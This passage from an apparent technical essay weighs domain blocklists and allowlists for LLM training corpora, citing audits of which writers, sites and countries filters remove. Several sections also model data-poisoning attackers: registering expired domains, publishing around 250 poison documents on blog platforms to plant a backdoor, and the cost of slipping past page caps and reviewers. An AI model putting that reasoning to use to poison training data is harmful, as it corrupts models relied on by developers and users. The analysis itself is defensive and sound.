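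An attacker could use the same list to find sites that a provider crawled heavily, then watch for one to expire. This risk is real but modest, because the list includes only the largest sources and attackers can already search Common Crawl's public index cheaply for well-crawled domains. The provider also has the list first and can check those domains for new owners before its next crawl.

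## Whose writing domain filters remove

When a corpus builder rejects a domain, the corpus loses the work of everyone who writes there. Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after count of the writers that a security blocklist or a domain-age rule removes. Most audits of corpus filters test word lists and quality classifiers, which are applied to a page's text rather than its address. The most direct evidence on domain rules comes from counting where pages are and working out which ones a rule would cut.

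### What a list of large domains would keep

*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides data for such counts: domain statistics for 96 unfiltered snapshots and the URLs in three filtered corpora. Hagar posted the URL lists in *LLM-training-URLs* under the name nhagar. They contain 365 million URLs for C4 (a corpus that Google built from one 2019 snapshot), 968 million for RefinedWeb and 7.18 billion for the multilingual corpus CulturaX. Anyone with a copy of a blocklist could match it against these lists.

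For single snapshots, Common Crawl publishes totals itself. Its March 2025 snapshot had 2.74 billion pages on 44.6 million registered domains, an average of about 62 pages each. For December 2025, Common Crawl also lists the 500 domains with the most pages, which is enough to estimate what an allowlist of the largest domains would keep:

| Domains on the allowlist | Share of the snapshot's pages kept |
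|---|---|
| Largest 10 | 1.6% |
| Largest 100 | 3.3% |
| Largest 500 | 5.6% |
| Largest 10,000 | About 14% (extrapolated) |

The last row assumes that page counts keep falling with rank as they do between the 100th and 500th domains. The other rows are upper limits for lists of their size, because any list ranked by popularity or links would include some domains with fewer pages. All the shares are of a Common Crawl snapshot. Big sites make up a larger share of the whole web, because Common Crawl limits how much it fetches from them.

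Filtered text can also come from many domains that each supply only a small share. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), the most common domain in C4, patents.google.com, accounts for less than 0.05% of the corpus. Image datasets can be more concentrated. In LAION-2B-en, one Shopify image server supplies more than 6% of the entries, so blocking it by mistake could remove pictures from many small shops.

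Keeping only the 500 listed domains would drop 94% of pages, but an attacker could still publish on some of those domains. The largest is blogspot.com, with 19.4 million pages on 243,824 hosts. Hugging Face explains in its analysis of an April 2026 snapshot that this entry combines every blog on Google's Blogger service. The list also includes wixsite.com, weebly.com and substack.com, where anyone can open a site without buying a domain.

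### Small sites and small countries

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) compared large domains with ordinary ones. They took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each of C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and drew 2,000 at random from the 10.1 million domains that appear in all three corpora. Paid annotators labelled each site with one or more purposes.

| Type of site | Share of the largest 2,000 domains | Share of random domains |
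|---|---|---|
| News and periodicals | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Social media and forums | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| Encyclopedias and databases | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| Academic | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Blogs | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| Organisation or personal sites | 12.7% | 71.2% |

An allowlist of the largest domains would therefore keep newspapers but drop most sites run by clubs, small firms and individuals. Longpre and colleagues estimate that organisation and personal sites supply 46% to 57% of the tokens in the three corpora, though with wide error margins. The random sample probably understates the loss, because it included only sites found in all three corpora. The list would also still admit text from strangers, because about a fifth of the largest domains mainly host user content.

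A filter that kept only the 500 largest domains would remove nearly everything under some countries' and languages' own domain endings. The March 2025 snapshot had about 10 million pages under .ng, .pk, .ph, .is and .cat, the endings for Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, Iceland and the Catalan language. None of the 500 largest domains in December had any of these endings. The filter would keep the Catalan and Icelandic editions of Wikipedia but remove local newspapers and government sites.

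Domain endings are a poor guide to where people write, however. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million mostly English-language websites with an "about" page. It could assign a country to 63.2% of the sites from the text of those pages, but to only 10.4% from country endings. Many Nigerian sites use .com, for example, so the count above misses some Nigerian pages that an allowlist would keep and some that it would drop.

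Domain filters had few pages from some countries to remove in the first place. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, located the servers behind 175,000 URLs from C4. For every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, they found about 340 in India, ten in the Philippines, six in Pakistan and three in Nigeria. Many sites rent servers abroad, so these figures exaggerate the imbalance, but all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers.

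### What happened when researchers removed whole domains

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) tested removing whole domains, though for consent rather than security. It excluded sites that had opted out of crawling, which affects a corpus as a blocklist does. The biggest losses included the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*, as well as WebMD, Healthline and BioMed Central. The listed news sites accounted for about 1 billion tokens and the medical sites for about 10 billion.

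Common Crawl summarises the result as a "close-to-zero" difference in general knowledge between models trained with and without the excluded sites. This is good evidence that developers can exclude some famous sources without measurably affecting a model, presumably because other pages repeat the same facts. It is weaker evidence about small sites, which may be the only source on a subject that no benchmark covers.

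Respecting opt-outs disproportionately removes large sites. In the audit by Longpre and colleagues, 26.5% of the largest domains had a restrictive robots.txt file, compared with 3.4% of random ones. By April 2024, nearly 45% of the news tokens from the largest domains were on sites that fully barred at least one AI or archive crawler, up from 3% a year earlier. A builder who honored every opt-out and also used a top-domain allowlist would lose many newspapers to the opt-outs and most small sites to the allowlist. None of these audits breaks its losses down by domain age, so they can't show how much news coverage a minimum-age rule would remove.

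### Word lists and quality filters

The best-known audit of excluded text examined C4's word list, which removes any page containing a word such as "porn" or "sex". Dodge and colleagues compared versions of C4 made with and without the list. It cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 8%, but removed 21% of the tokens, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining pages about 430. The list removes long articles more often because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

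In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Researchers also estimated each page's dialect using a model trained on tweets. The word list removed 42% of pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. This gap is too large to dismiss, even though the labels are rough because web pages differ from tweets.

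A domain list doesn't filter articles by individual words, but a builder may use words to decide which hosts to block, as the Japanese corpus's builders did. A bias in the word list can then remove a whole site instead of one page.

Later research confirmed that filters affect groups unequally, but found that which groups lose more depends on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports and tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English pages each, taken from an August 2024 snapshot. They identified named people in the text, looked up their gender and origin in a database built from Wikidata, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. The study uses "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries.

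| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

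Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters meant to reduce harm make vulnerable groups, especially women, less visible. The evidence is strong for C4's word list and weak for Perspective, where the groups differ by at most 0.02 percentage points. The quality filters removed mentions of men more often. They were also poor at removing harmful text, since the one based on Wikipedia kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the other methods flagged as harmful.

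The study covers people who are written about and have a Wikidata entry, so it can't show whose own writing filters remove. It reviews URL blocklists as a filtering method, but they aren't among the seven filters it tested. Among Western women, pornographic actor was the occupation that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed most often. A domain list aimed at pornography could easily have a similar effect, and could also remove performers' own accounts of their work, which suggests testing adult-site lists for both.

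Lucy and colleagues came closer to measuring the writers themselves. They used each site's "about" page to identify its subject and its owner's occupation and location, then ran ten quality and language filters, none of them a domain filter, on another page from the same site. One set of rules about length, repetition and symbols, first used for DeepMind's Gopher and later for RefinedWeb, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. The same rules removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers' sites and 16% from counsellors' sites.

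Rates under these rules varied much less by region, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia. Many of the affected sites communicate mainly through pictures or list products, so their text looks poor on its own. A domain rule that also removed small personal sites would add to the losses artists and small traders already face.

There is less evidence on health sites. C4's word list removed some medical pages, but nobody seems to have counted the sexual-health or sex-education sites on an adult domain list. A dataset builder could check the addresses in a directory of clinics against the list before filtering with it. Searching for the clinics in a finished corpus is less reliable, because a missing page may have failed a language or quality test instead.

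### Repairing the list by hand

When building RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues looked for mistakes only in the blocklist entries with the most matches. This was a good use of their time. They report that Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr were among the top domains in the finished corpus, so one mistaken entry for a platform of that size could remove millions of pages.

To catch mistakes about small sites too, a builder could check a random sample of their entries and let site owners look up their own sites and appeal. The sample would at least give an error rate.

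Letting a blogging platform back into the training data also gives attackers a free place to publish poisoned pages. The dataset builder can limit this risk by treating each blog as a separate site, so that a blocklist entry can remove one bad blog without removing the other 243,823 on blogspot.com. An attacker can still create a new blog in minutes.

### Giving doubtful sites less weight

Instead of excluding a doubtful domain, a builder can keep a random share of its pages or limit their number. The two methods have very different effects on an attacker, as this illustration shows:

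| Treatment of a doubtful domain | Attacker with 250 pages | Attacker with 2,500 pages | Honest site with 62 pages | Honest site with 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude it | 0 kept | 0 kept | 0 kept | 0 kept |
| Keep one page in ten | 25 kept | 250 kept | 6 kept | 100 kept |
| Keep at most 50 pages | 50 kept | 50 kept | 50 kept | 50 kept |

Keeping one page in ten is a poor tradeoff, because it removes 90% of every honest site and an attacker can make up the loss by publishing more pages. A limit of 50 pages, like the one for young domains, is easy to get around but preserves far more of the web than exclusion does.

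If the aim is to stop a backdoor, the limit should count documents, because the number of poison documents is what mattered in experiments by Souly and colleagues. A token limit would produce a very different corpus. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a collection of German academic web pages, reports that one host supplies 9.3% of the web-page tokens from only 0.09% of the documents. A token limit would remove much of that host's long texts but might not affect an attacker with 250 short pages. The collection keeps each document's source, so its users can choose their own limits.

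A builder could also keep every page but give doubtful ones less weight during training. Nobody seems to have tested whether 250 poison documents still create a backdoor when each has a tenth of the normal weight.

### Sending doubtful pages to a reviewer

Human review could recover a lot of the text that filters flag. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters for harmful content, annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the pretraining filters flagged. They weren't looking for poison, so the figure doesn't predict the results of a security review. They also had to weigh competing harms. For example, they marked 41 sentences about sex work for removal because the wording treated sex workers as commodities, but wanted to keep 22 others because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

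Reading the roughly 18 million pages that RefinedWeb's blocklist would flag in one snapshot would take one person about 150 years of full-time work, at one minute per page. Reviewing domains instead of pages is more realistic. Longpre and colleagues paid $6,972 for 14,228 rows of annotations, or 49 cents each. At that rate, judging 100,000 doubtful domains once each would cost about $49,000, and a language model could do a first pass for less.

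A reviewer who approves a domain admits all its pages, so one wrongly approved domain could let in all 250 of an attacker's documents. If reviewers wrongly approved one poisoned domain in five, the attacker would need five domains on average to get one through, which would cost about $56.

Keeping a page limit after approval would reduce this risk, but would also remove pages from large honest sites. Alternatively, the builder could admit only five pages from each doubtful domain until someone had reviewed it. An attacker avoiding review would then need 50 domains, which would cost about $559 to register. An honest site with 62 pages would have 57 held back until it was reviewed.
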